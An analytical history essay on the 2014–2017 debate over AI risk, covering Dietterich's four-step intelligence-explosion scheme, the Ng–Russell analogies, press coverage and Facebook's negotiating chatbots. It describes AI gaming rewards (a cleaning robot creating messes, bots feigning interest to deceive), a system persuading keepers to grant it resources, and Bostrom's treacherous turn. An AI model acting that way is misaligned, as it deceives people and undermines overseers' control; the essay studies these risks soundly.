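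A machine often doesn't need the best answer. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played a form of the game with 10¹⁶¹ distinguishable situations. It had no guaranteed solution to the full game, but in 2017 it convincingly beat four of the world's top ten players. The limits set by complexity, like the limits on computing power that Norvig raised, apply to people too, so complexity gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

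The objection is more useful against the claim that improvement would be explosive. Extra speed alone might achieve little, so a self-improving machine would have to keep finding new shortcuts, and these might get harder to find. Dietterich's Edge essay made finding such shortcuts a condition of an explosion, but admitted that few computer scientists would claim their research had reached its limits. He and Horvitz also conceded in October that nobody had done formal work on the possibility in any depth and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies". A few such jumps might be enough for Bostrom's argument.

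### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

Dietterich's Edge essay was more constructive than the complexity argument suggests. He argued that an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to build a system that could repeatedly do the following.

1. It runs experiments on the world, since reasoning alone rarely takes knowledge beyond what people already have.
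2. From the results, it discovers simplifying structures that get around the difficulty of NP-hard problems.
3. It uses these discoveries to design and build new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives those new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can run experiments and build successors of their own.

He thought people could already automate versions of steps 1 and 3, but knew of no system that had done step 4. He expected most of the new devices to fail, as most prototypes do, but he could not rule out an explosion if there were enough attempts.

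Dietterich considered regulating step 3 but thought such rules would be difficult to enforce. He wanted to control step 4 instead, by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to its creations. Some people had objected that a devious system might persuade its keepers to give it more resources. He answered that this made great science fiction, but that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day.

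They do, but the devices they test aren't trying to get around the limits, so his everyday evidence is weakest for the machines that would matter most. Step 4 could also happen without deceit. If a company's new system does good work and a rival is about to deploy its own, the company has an ordinary commercial reason to give its system more computers and less supervision, and could complete the loop itself through a series of approved upgrades. Dietterich sensibly wrote that people must understand such systems before devoting large resources to them, but a rule requiring this would face the same enforcement problem that put him off regulating step 3. The scheme is still valuable because it turns a vague fear into a sequence that people can watch for and identifies a particular thing not to do.

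### The grant and the presidential address

Dietterich had told GiveWell in 2014 that research grants would probably get more academics interested in safety. He soon became an example himself. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and after an open competition it recommended $200,000 for Dietterich's project on helping AI systems detect when something is unfamiliar. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, lists the project's early results, including the alarming finding that the more data his team used to train a common type of classifier, the more confident it became that objects of a completely new kind belonged to a kind it had been trained on.

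Dietterich devoted his AAAI presidential address, given in Phoenix on 14 February 2016, to the subject. In the published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), he argued that AI wasn't yet robust enough for self-driving cars, surgery, stock trading, power grids or autonomous weapons, and he supported a treaty banning such weapons. He again used the car told to rush to the airport as an example of a wrongly specified goal. But he concentrated on errors in a system's model of the world and on things the model leaves out, which he called "unknown unknowns".

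Dietterich described eight ideas for dealing with these. One is to judge a plan by its worst outcomes instead of its average. Suppose one conservation policy leaves 100 animals alive three times out of four and none otherwise, while another always leaves 60. The riskier policy has the better average, 75, but the worst tenth of its outcomes are all extinctions, so a cautious planner chooses the other. Dietterich cited a proof that this caution also protects against mistakes in the planner's probabilities. A planner that looks at the worst tenth of outcomes is preparing for an adversary who can make any sequence of events up to ten times as likely as the planner believes.

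Another idea is to detect when a model doesn't apply. Dietterich's team had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. It did well in tests, but samples from streams also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the program had to assign each of these to an insect group. When the team set it to reject pictures it classified with low confidence, it wrongly rejected more than 20 percent of the known insects and accepted a similar share of the unfamiliar objects. Dietterich suggested putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. This worked better in a test with letters of the alphabet, but keeping missed anomalies below 5 percent meant rejecting half of the familiar letters.

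He also recommended having several methods available in case one fails. For example, a program called SATzilla, which picks a suitable solver for each satisfiability problem, solved 92 percent of a set of test problems within 20 minutes, compared with 80 percent for the best single solver.

These are methods for making ordinary systems fail less often, and they wouldn't solve Bostrom's problem. An anomaly detector can warn a machine that its situation is unfamiliar, but it wouldn't catch a machine pursuing the wrong goal in a familiar one. Even so, Dietterich's diagnosis was close to Russell's point about omitted variables. Dietterich told AAAI that optimisation is not robust because it assumes the objective is correct, and that the best solution often lies at the edge of what is allowed, where the model is most likely to be wrong. In a later interview about the grant, he said that the big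 risk was building the wrong system, and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, didn't go rogue but "was just doing what it had been programmed to do".

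## Overpopulation on Mars and Rutherford's "moonshine": the two analogies of the debate

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 with Dietterich and Horvitz, later built AI systems at Google and then became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, and policy writers were still repeating the comparison in late 2017. Russell preferred a story from nuclear physics, in which Ernest Rutherford dismisses atomic power as "moonshine" and the next day Leo Szilard works out how to get it. Russell had told this story before Ng made his comparison, in a November 2014 comment on Lanier, where he used it against Brooks's timescale of centuries.

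### Ng's comparison and its versions

Ng made the comparison in an interview for the website Fusion. According to a later copy of the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution in Martian colonies, and someone could ask how he could not care about them, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

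Ng changed the wording of the Mars analogy as he repeated it. Montgomery (2023) quotes another version from 2015, in which Ng allows for "a race of killer robots in the far future". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer Ng wrote on Quora while at Baidu, the worry is "AI evil superintelligence", and he adds, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The worry is "killer robots" in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) and "evil AI killer robots" in a report of a talk at Stanford (Lynch, 2017).

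In the Fusion interview, Ng was explaining what he personally didn't work on. Most later versions of the remark are about worrying, so they sound like advice to everyone, which is harder to defend. LessWrong readers disagreed about how much he had meant even in the interview. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one reader pointed out that Ng had said only that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into it. Another replied that he had compared it to a problem that would be absurd to work on. In practice Ng was fairly tolerant. He had already been on one committee on the subject, and in 2016 he told his audience that he didn't object to such committees, "but I don't want to be on it".

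The phrase "killer robots" also caused confusion. In 2017, 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) cited Ng as a less concerned observer, quoting a version of his Mars analogy that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". But an autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people without turning evil, and Ng had been talking about machines that might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

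### Ng's reasons

Ng told Fusion that he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. His evidence was that translation systems trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. On Quora he added that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which is limited by the supply of labelled data.

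The translation example shows that the systems of 2015 learned much less efficiently than people. But a machine doesn't have to learn efficiently if it can read far more than a person, so the example doesn't establish that human-level AI was centuries away. The Mars comparison also leaves out Ng's own doubt about timing. He wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one", and his estimate to Fusion of hundreds or thousands of years included the words "I don't know".

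Ng also argued that intelligence is different from sentience. He said computers were becoming more intelligent, but most people he talked to didn't think the machines were on the path to consciousness. This answers films about robots but not Russell, whose argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, labelled his reply to Ng "Timelines, malevolence confusion".

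Ng's claim that there was no productive work to do was stronger, at least in early 2015. A year earlier, Russell had told GiveWell that researchers had no technical framework for the problem. But by the end of 2016, Russell and his colleagues had published "The Off-Switch Game", and Ng was still using the Mars comparison in March 2017.

Finally, he thought jobs were the bigger worry. He expected machines to displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and in March 2016 he predicted that this would begin within a couple of years. He suggested a basic income or, since the United States might not be ready for one, paying people to study. A year later he complained that talk of evil AI helped whitewash the problem. He also wrote on Quora that such fears were already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom",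 but gave no examples there. Job losses may well have deserved more attention than superintelligence in 2016, but that doesn't affect whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

Ng told Fusion that even creativity might one day be possible for computers. Unlike Bishop, he didn't claim that any human ability was permanently beyond them. He and Russell therefore disagreed mainly about how much time there was and whether anyone could use it well.

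### What Rutherford said

Rutherford directed the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge and was the world's leading nuclear physicist. He made the remark on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but reports of it differ. A cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), has him saying that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine". The Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version with an important condition, that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

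With that condition, Rutherford was right. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, a huge amount for one atom. But only about one proton in 100 million caused a split, as Rutherford explained in a 1936 lecture. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the splits released. Backreaction compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN.

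According to Backreaction's summary, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Some of the evidence fits. Rutherford talked to a reporter in 1914 about the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's new novel, according to Herald's *Radio Activity*. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that research on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence.

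Other evidence that Badash and colleagues collected fits less well. In a private letter, apparently from around 1919, Rutherford reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on such an ancient planet, and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." In the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. He is unlikely to have said this publicly if he was trying to hide the neutron route. It seems more likely that he sincerely doubted the energy could be used but was careful not to rule it out.

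Russell gave a less careful version in 2017, when he told Edge that Rutherford had simply denied that nuclear weapons were possible, and that the official position of physics was that "it could never happen". In fact, physicists disagreed among themselves. A news agency story about Rutherford's speech quoted three scientists who accepted his technical points and two who were more hopeful. One of those two, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

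Niels Bohr would have been a better example for Russell. In January 1936 he said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Bohr knew more than anyone had in 1933, and that knowledge made him pessimistic. Less than three years later, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. When Otto Frisch explained the discovery to him, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

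### Szilard's chain reaction

Rutherford's remark bothered Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year and was living in London. A nucleus repels a proton because both have a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can get in. Szilard realised that if some element absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could release four, and the four eight. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have split about as many nuclei as there are in a kilogram of uranium. This would get around Rutherford's difficulty, because the experimenter would no longer have to use energy to fire a particle at every nucleus.

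In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2016 reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell put Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction "less than 24 hours" after Rutherford's speech. Russell told Edge that the physicists' position "went from never to sixteen hours". He took the date from the historian Richard Rhodes, who writes that Szilard had the idea on 12 September while crossing a London street.

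Badash and colleagues order the events differently. They write that Szilard first went to the Cavendish and proposed a chain reaction using charged particles, which Rutherford knew to be hopeless. Szilard later told Edward Teller, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office." The rejection may have led him to think about neutrons, and the idea came to him on a walk that they don't date. A trip to Cambridge and a rejection are hard to fit into sixteen hours. Szilard filed his first patent application on the subject in the spring of 1934, which is a firmer date, so the gap may have been several months.

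Szilard had described what a suitable element would do without knowing of one that did it. He thought beryllium would work, and indium also looked promising, but both failed. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent to keep it secret, and asked to withdraw the patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just obtained the result in Berlin that proved him right, and about a month later Szilard cabled London to disregard his letter. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after Rutherford's speech.

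Russell acknowledged part of this. He told Edge that he didn't think the same thing could happen with AI, because AI needs more than one breakthrough, and that even Szilard's idea had taken five or six years to demonstrate. That figure fits the 1939 experiments, which showed that splitting uranium releases more than one neutron, but the reactor took longer.

### What the Mars comparison assumes

Ng's comparison assumes that the problem is distant, that people will see it coming, and that waiting does little harm. All three are true of overpopulation on Mars. If 1,000 settlers arrived and their population grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 700 years to reach a billion. Even then it would take another 35 years to double, so settlers who took a census would have decades to act, and they would still be in charge.

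The dispute was over whether AI would be like this. Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's treacherous turn are both reasons to think the last stage could be fast or hard to detect, and that people might not be able to correct a mistake afterwards. Ng could reasonably doubt both ideas, but the comparison rests on the assumption that they are wrong.

In October 2019 Russell replied to the Mars analogy in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that much of its force comes from how unlikely anyone is to try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world was already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to resettle all of humanity there "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat". He also argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will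 take as well as on when the problem will arrive; if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

Russell's replacement analogies have their own hidden assumptions. Nobody could settle Mars without solving the problem of air, because the first settlers would die. A sceptic might expect AI companies to have to solve control in the same way, because customers won't buy machines that disobey them. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will hit, and nobody disputes that it would do damage, but neither was true of AI. Russell's point about lead time doesn't depend on either comparison, though, and Ng's analogy doesn't account for it.

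After 2017, critics also used the comparison against Ng. Montgomery called it flawed and wrote that Ng had greatly underestimated the speed and impact of AI. The criticism about impact is partly unfair, since Ng had spent those years warning about AI's effect on jobs.

### What the moonshine story can support

Russell's story shows that a leading expert can dismiss a technology shortly before someone finds the missing idea, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *Book Review* opens with Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong", though the reviewer says he is only half joking in applying it to Russell. Experts' dismissals can also be correct, as physicists' rejection of perpetual motion machines has been for well over a century.

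Some dismissals in nuclear physics proved correct. In 1922 the Cambridge physicist Francis Aston considered whether turning hydrogen into helium might get out of control and detonate all the water on Earth. He judged the chance too remote to take seriously, and later hydrogen bombs did not set off such a reaction. Around 1900 people also wondered whether radium would light their bicycles, and it never did. Russell chose a case in which the expert's denial was wrong, but judging how reliable expert denials are requires counting cases like these too.

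The story is also only about forecasting. The atomic bomb did what its builders intended, so it gives no evidence about whether a machine might escape its builders' control. The story gives some support to Ng, who doubted that early worry would lead to useful work, because Szilard's foresight made little difference. He saw the danger years before anyone had split uranium, kept his patent secret and tried to organise other scientists to limit the spread of the idea. On 27 January 1939 a group at Columbia University that had just confirmed fission agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet", but Bohr and Fermi had announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the day before.

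Dafoe and Russell used the Rutherford story to argue that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. They didn't claim that superintelligence was near, and Russell had put it more than 25 years away in a poll by Etzioni. But they argued that people don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are distant.

### The cost of waiting

Ng would be right if research on controlling AI took 20 years and human-level AI were certain to be 100 years away. Researchers could then wait 80 years and still finish in time, and they would probably do the work better because they would know more about the systems they had to control.

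Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that human-level AI arrives within 20 years and a further 20 percent chance that it arrives in the 20 years after that, spread evenly over each period. If researchers wait 20 years to start, they will have nothing ready if AI arrives before then. Even if they start immediately, their research will be unfinished if AI arrives in year 12. The benefit of starting early therefore depends on how useful unfinished research would be.

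The table shows the uncovered risk, which is the chance that AI arrives in those 40 years before the research is ready. In cases where half-finished research gives half the protection, AI that arrives halfway through the research counts as half.

| Arrival of human-level AI | Value of early research | Uncovered risk if work starts now | Uncovered risk if work starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
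| Certain to be 100 years away | Any | 0% | 0% |
| 10% chance within 20 years, 20% in the next 20 | Only finished research helps | 10% | 30% |
| Same | Half-finished research gives half the protection | 5% | 20% |
| Same | As above, but work from the first 20 years proves useless | 20% | 20% |

Waiting does no harm in the first row, where the date is certain, or in the last, where early work is wasted because nobody yet knows what the systems will be like. Ng's argument holds if either of these is true, while Russell's holds only if there is a real chance that the systems will arrive early and early research has some lasting value.

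Russell didn't need much confidence in either, though. If there is a 30 percent chance that the third row is right and a 70 percent chance that the last one is, starting now lowers the uncovered risk by 4.5 percentage points on average. If an uncovered arrival has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, starting now lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost half a percentage point, which is a lot to gain from the work of a few dozen people. A sceptic could dispute all of these numbers, but would have to argue for lower ones rather than just say that AI will probably take a long time.

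None of this obliged Ng to do the research himself. A field with thousands of members can leave such work to a few, and he may have been more useful improving speech recognition.

Another option was a compromise: wait for a clear sign that human-level AI was coming, and start the research then. That works if the sign comes early enough. In nuclear physics, the unmistakable sign was the discovery of fission, and Fermi's reactor followed four years later. With four years' notice, a 20-year research programme would be only a fifth complete, unless a frightened government assigned far more people to it and the problem was one that more people could solve faster.

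## Researchers' complaints about Terminator press coverage

Newspapers and websites often illustrated stories about AI risk with film robots such as the Terminator. Researchers who thought the risk was negligible disliked this because it made their field look sinister, and those who took the risk seriously thought it made their argument look silly. Both groups complained that reporters misdescribed what existing systems could do and turned an argument about machines with mistaken goals into a story about conscious, hostile ones. Some also feared that the coverage would cost the field money or lead to bad regulation.

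### The open letter in the newspapers

The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* summarised the January 2015 open letter fairly well, but its headline was wrong, since the signers wanted more research and had not pledged to rein anything in. Statt's CNET article, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. Silicon Republic illustrated *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) with a picture of a Terminator. IFLScience wrote in a caption that leading thinkers wanted "to prevent the creation of terminators".

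Some outlets were more careful. Any signer could have accepted the headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), although the story still included a photograph of a humanoid robot.

In *Rise of the Machines* (2015), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained of "harrowing headlines" about the letter. He objected to the claim as well as the coverage, calling the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction".

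The angriest complaint came from a journalist. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying to their readers. It also blamed them for working too fast and interviewing nobody, which seems a likelier explanation for the coverage than dishonesty. The magazine's writer interviewed people behind the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, told him that the press went for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

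Selman agreed with Krakovna's institute more about the press coverage than about the risk from AI. He thought "a few people" should work on runaway AI, and that they would first have to define the problem. But soon after the Popular Science article came out, Musk announced his $10 million for the institute's grants and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had exaggerated a concern that the institute did have.

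Selman also gave an example of research he considered reasonable. He said engineers often give systems fairly high-level goals and should make sure the systems don't achieve them "by something dramatically different than you could anticipate". This concern is very close to Bostrom's worry about the paper-clip machine, but Selman offered it as a sensible alternative to worrying about superintelligence.

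### "Genuine" AI researchers

At the end of January, Bill Gates said that he was also concerned about AI. Popular Science responded with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which claimed that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them". The writer had interviewed Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; and the two founders of Vicarious, a start-up in which Musk had invested.

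He said that he had picked these people for their work on machine learning and deep learning, not for their opinions. That is a fair way to learn what four experts think, but it can't support a claim about everyone who builds AI systems, a group that includes Russell. The four were also less dismissive than the headline. LeCun called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", and the writer acknowledged that Bengio hadn't ruled out danger in the future. The last paragraph claimed only that researchers saw superintelligence as a low priority. Slate Star Codex quoted the article that May as an example of one-sided reporting and responded with a list of researchers who were concerned.

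*Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the March issue of Popular Science, quoted Bengio as saying that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might turn away investors and students, and he feared that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. The article gave little reason to worry about losing investors, since it reported that as many as 170 start-ups were pursuing AI and that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind.

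Some non-sceptics also worried about clumsy political intervention. In *(misleading title removed)*, the LessWrong argument over Dietterich and Horvitz's statement, one commenter wrote that science journalists in general could not be trusted on AI or its dangers. He thought that involving Congress or the media without experts as intermediaries would probably do more harm than good. He also suspected that MIRI was rapidly becoming mainstream, and seemed pleased about it.

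Popular Science tried to correct the Terminator story but still portrayed dangerous AI as malicious. Its March article described superintelligence as the point when AI outsmarts people "and then enslaves and slaughters them", and reassured readers that AI is "not smart enough to turn sinister". It didn't explain that Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to turn evil.

### Horvitz and the reassuring headlines

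Reporters also exaggerated in the other direction. When Horvitz said in his January prize video that he didn't expect people to lose control of AI, City A.M. ran the headline *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence*. Another story, archived on News Sniffer as *Artificial intelligence 'will not end human race'* (2015), began with Horvitz dismissing the threat and only later quoted his call to "remain vigilant". HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* set him against the company's founder with the line "Microsoft: 'AI Isn't A Threat'. Bill Gates: 'Yes It Is'".

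The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* was both reassuring and alarming. It opened with Horvitz's view that AI systems could achieve consciousness, and its pictures came from the films *Ex Machina* and *Avengers*. It also reported that Hawking had warned about "conscious machines", but its quotes from him don't mention consciousness.

Horvitz said on American radio in April 2015 that stories putting him and Gates "at different poles" were "really over-interpretation and amplifications of some words" (Galef 2015, *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*). He said the two had discussed AI risk at length and agreed that it needed attention. The complaint was fair, but he had made his position easy to misreport. He expected things to go well because people would take precautions, and few headline writers would mention the precautions.

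### The Facebook chatbots

In the summer of 2017, reporters described an ordinary change to a Facebook experiment as an emergency. Researchers there were teaching software agents to bargain over objects. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) explains that they collected many negotiations between people, trained the agents on this data, and then improved them by training them to get good deals instead of just producing likely sentences.

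In the second stage, which Facebook's *Deal or no deal* describes, an agent negotiated with another agent and received a reward at the end that depended on the deal. The training program used that reward to adjust the agent's choice of every word. Grammar did not affect the reward, so a garbled sentence that won eight points' worth of objects received the same reward as a clear one. When both agents were learning, each could adapt to the other's odd phrasing, and they drifted away from English. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) printed some of the results, such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers prevented the drift by letting only one agent learn while the other remained a fixed model that imitated people. The learner presumably did better if it kept to language that such a model could handle.

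They did this because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people," said Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, quoted in The Independent (2017). A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* and added that the system was experimental, not production software.

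The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported all this calmly in June, explaining that the researchers had needed to "tweak" their model. The panic came several weeks later. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines in which Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, or had stopped "a Skynet scenario before it begins", a reference to the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

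Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a 31 July post, according to BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*. He pointed out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time, and argued that if this counted as shutting down AI, then every researcher who had ever stopped a program had done it.

In The Register, other researchers responded to the headlines. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon said that the chatbots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Ryan Lowe, a research intern at OpenAI, said that agents working together on a simple task often develop an efficient code, and that this was "nothing to be concerned about". Lipton also partly blamed companies' research labs, which he thought promoted their results too aggressively. Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its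 advances in AI.

The Register was slightly wrong to report that Facebook had fixed a software bug. According to Facebook, the agents had done what their training rewarded. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Batra's explanation that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". The researchers cared about English but had left it out of the objective, like the village's water in the example of Russell's argument about omitted variables. Batra wrote in his post, which Bold Business quotes at more length, that agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward".

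The Facebook chatbot story that reporters used to show machines rebelling was a small, harmless case of value misalignment. The researchers noticed the problem and corrected it without any resistance, so it wasn't evidence that such problems would be hard to control. The Independent also mentioned a more interesting result, that the chatbots learned to feign interest in an object so they could later pretend that giving it up was a sacrifice. They may have copied this trick from the human negotiations they learned from, which were full of tactics. But readers worried about AI would have learned more from either result than from the claim that Facebook had panicked.

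### How much of the coverage was alarmist

Somebody complained about each of these stories, so they can't show what most coverage was like. Ethan Fast, then at Stanford, and the same Horvitz mentioned above measured coverage in one newspaper for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They thought that public fears might lead to regulation with serious consequences, and that inflated expectations could end in "smashed hopes", as they had before.

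For "Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence", Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz gathered the more than three million articles that the New York Times had published between January 1986 and May 2016, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and its optimism about AI on five-point scales, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed.

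Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds became much more common after 2009. In that time, the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control grew to more than three times its 1980s level. A researcher could therefore have noticed far more stories about runaway machines even though most of the coverage stayed optimistic.

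The figure for loss of control is based on little data. Workers found 231 mentions over the whole period, less than 3 percent of the paragraphs, and one worker's vote was enough to count a mention. Fast and Horvitz tested that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected didn't belong. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes but missed 41 percent of the paragraphs that did belong. But a steady error rate wouldn't by itself produce a rising trend, and Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on Reddit between 2010 and 2015.

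The study is good evidence that coverage in the New York Times was not mostly alarmist, but the Times is very different from a tabloid like the Sun. The study doesn't show whether stories about AI risk were accurate, because the workers rated mood, and a cheerful story can be as inaccurate as a frightening one. It also used "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as its example of losing control, so a careful summary of Bostrom and an article about killer androids would have gone in the same category.

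### What the complaints changed

The complaints helped correct errors about existing systems. Within days of the Facebook panic, several outlets had explained what happened. But the complaints don't seem to have changed editors' habits, since the headlines of 2017 were at least as sensational as those Popular Science had objected to in 2015.

The complaints did less to answer the argument about mistaken goals. Lipton's remark about a bowl of noodles is a good answer to someone who fears that chatbots are conscious, but neither Omohundro nor Bostrom had claimed anything like that. Arguing against the Terminator made it easy for researchers to treat a serious question as science fiction.

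Daniel Weld, who had written a 1994 paper on robot safety with Etzioni, discussed one of Russell's questions in *Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides from about 2016. Under the title "Terminator / Skynet", he quoted Russell asking whether anyone could prove that a system would never overwrite the goals people had given it, however smart it became. On the next slide, he called this "the Wrong Question" because an AI is very unlikely to "wake up and decide to kill us", though Russell hadn't asked about machines waking up.

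Yet Weld went on to explain the problem of wrong objectives well. A robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible will make messes to clean up. If its instructions forbid that, it may turn off the lights and leave obstacles on the floor so that a person will make the mess instead. If it has to keep the room as clean as possible, it does best by locking everybody out. Weld listed this problem among the real issues and called Skynet and the intelligence explosion "a dangerous distraction" from them.

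In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017), Matthew Rahtz, who worked in Zürich and had become interested in AI two years earlier, wrote that hyperbole about killer robots had long kept him from taking autonomous weapons seriously. When he read about them, he found a real danger of an arms race. He thought something similar was happening to research on long-term risk. Musk, Hawking and Gates had publicised the subject, but their remarks, taken out of context and mixed with Terminator articles, had made some researchers defensive and made the work look "silly". He feared that this would put off recruits and, worse, that the rest of the field might become hostile and ignore safer designs, such as machines that are uncertain about their reward.

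As an example of the damage done by press coverage, Rahtz cited a January 2017 report to the US Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientific advisers. JASON called claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed" because it saw no signs of a revolution in general AI. Rahtz pointed out that this argument answers people who think such AI is close, but the concern wasn't based on that belief. He couldn't show that press coverage had caused the misunderstanding, though, and JASON might have reached the same view without it.

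The publicity had also helped risk research. Rahtz recommended university courses on the wider effects of AI and more grants for risk research, partly because grants would signal that the work was credible. The Future of Life Institute was already awarding such grants with money from Musk, whose remarks had supplied many of the headlines.

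## Hinton, LeCun and Bengio on AI risk, 2014–2017

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were two of the four people Popular Science called on as "genuine" AI researchers in January 2015. They and Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto team won the ImageNet contest in 2012, are usually credited with developing deep learning. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, lists all three among the signers of the January 2015 open letter. Sceptics signed it too, so the three men's own remarks are better evidence of what they thought. Those remarks differ more than the press coverage suggested.

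### LeCun's case for precautions

LeCun, whom Slate Star Codex called probably the most vocal sceptic of AI risk, still expected machines to become intelligent. In February 2014, Piatetsky asked him how far AI would go and whether it would reach Kurzweil's singularity. He replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time" (Piatetsky, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, 2014).

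A LessWrong commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* summarised a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI wasn't near, but agreed with Musk that there would be important issues once it was. According to the summary, he thought people should discuss the subject in the meantime but not act, because there was some risk but less than the public thought.

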